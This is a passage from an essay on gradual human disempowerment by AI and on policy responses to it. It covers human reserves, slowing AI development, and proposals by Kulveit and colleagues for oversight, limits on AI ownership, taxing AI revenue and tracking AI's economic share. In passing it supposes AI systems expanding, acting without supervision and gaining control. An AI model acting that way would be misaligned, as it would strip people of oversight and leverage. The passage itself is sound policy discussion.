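Outsiders could ruin a reserve without entering it, by taking the water upstream or heating the planet. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. If that grew by 30% a year and came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would reach 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 16 years, enough to warm the planet by a degree or so. A few more years of such growth would be disastrous for farming everywhere. A useful reserve would need limits on heat and pollution outside its borders, and those limits could cost AI companies far more than the land itself would.

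This could be a reason to reserve the whole Earth instead of parts of it. AI systems that wanted to grow would have to expand into space, where there is much more room. This arrangement might appeal to them once space industry was cheap, but in a slow takeoff people would have to enforce it for years before then.

### Buying time

All of these protections are easier to set up while people's work still matters, and slowing AI down would give people more time to do it. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Bringing in evaluators was the easiest of the three steps, because a company can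 do it without waiting for anyone else.

Competition makes the other two much harder. Suppose one country holds its AI economy to 10% growth a year while a rival's grows by 30%. If the two economies start equal, the rival's will be more than five times as large after ten years. The cautious country might have treated its citizens better, but it would have little influence over the AI systems that ran most of the world. According to the Associated Press, Donald Trump vowed in the same month never to "stifle" AI.

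Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important sectors. Each measure would give up some of the value AI could create, so companies would have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopted it on its own could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps.

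A ban on AI ownership also conflicts with the hope that AI systems will defend property laws because they own property. The ban would stop AI-held wealth from overtaking people's wealth while it lasted. But if it failed, people would face AI systems that had never benefited from the laws that protected everyone else.

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty that shuts down all development of superintelligence. This would answer the competition objection if every important country joined and could check on the others. It would also keep people's labour valuable, and so preserve their leverage, for as long as the treaty held. Governments would be extremely hard to persuade, since each would be giving up a technology it hoped would make it rich and safe.

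Governments could start by measuring how much control people are losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. Voters could then see the change while they were still able to respond. Governments could also use these measures to trigger protections agreed in advance. For example, a public fund's stake could rise automatically as wages fell, so people wouldn't have to win a new political fight with less leverage each time.

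Kulveit and colleagues don't claim any of this would be enough. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't solve the problem. They also want research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could stay responsive to people, because they think nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society. But they believe people can still intervene.
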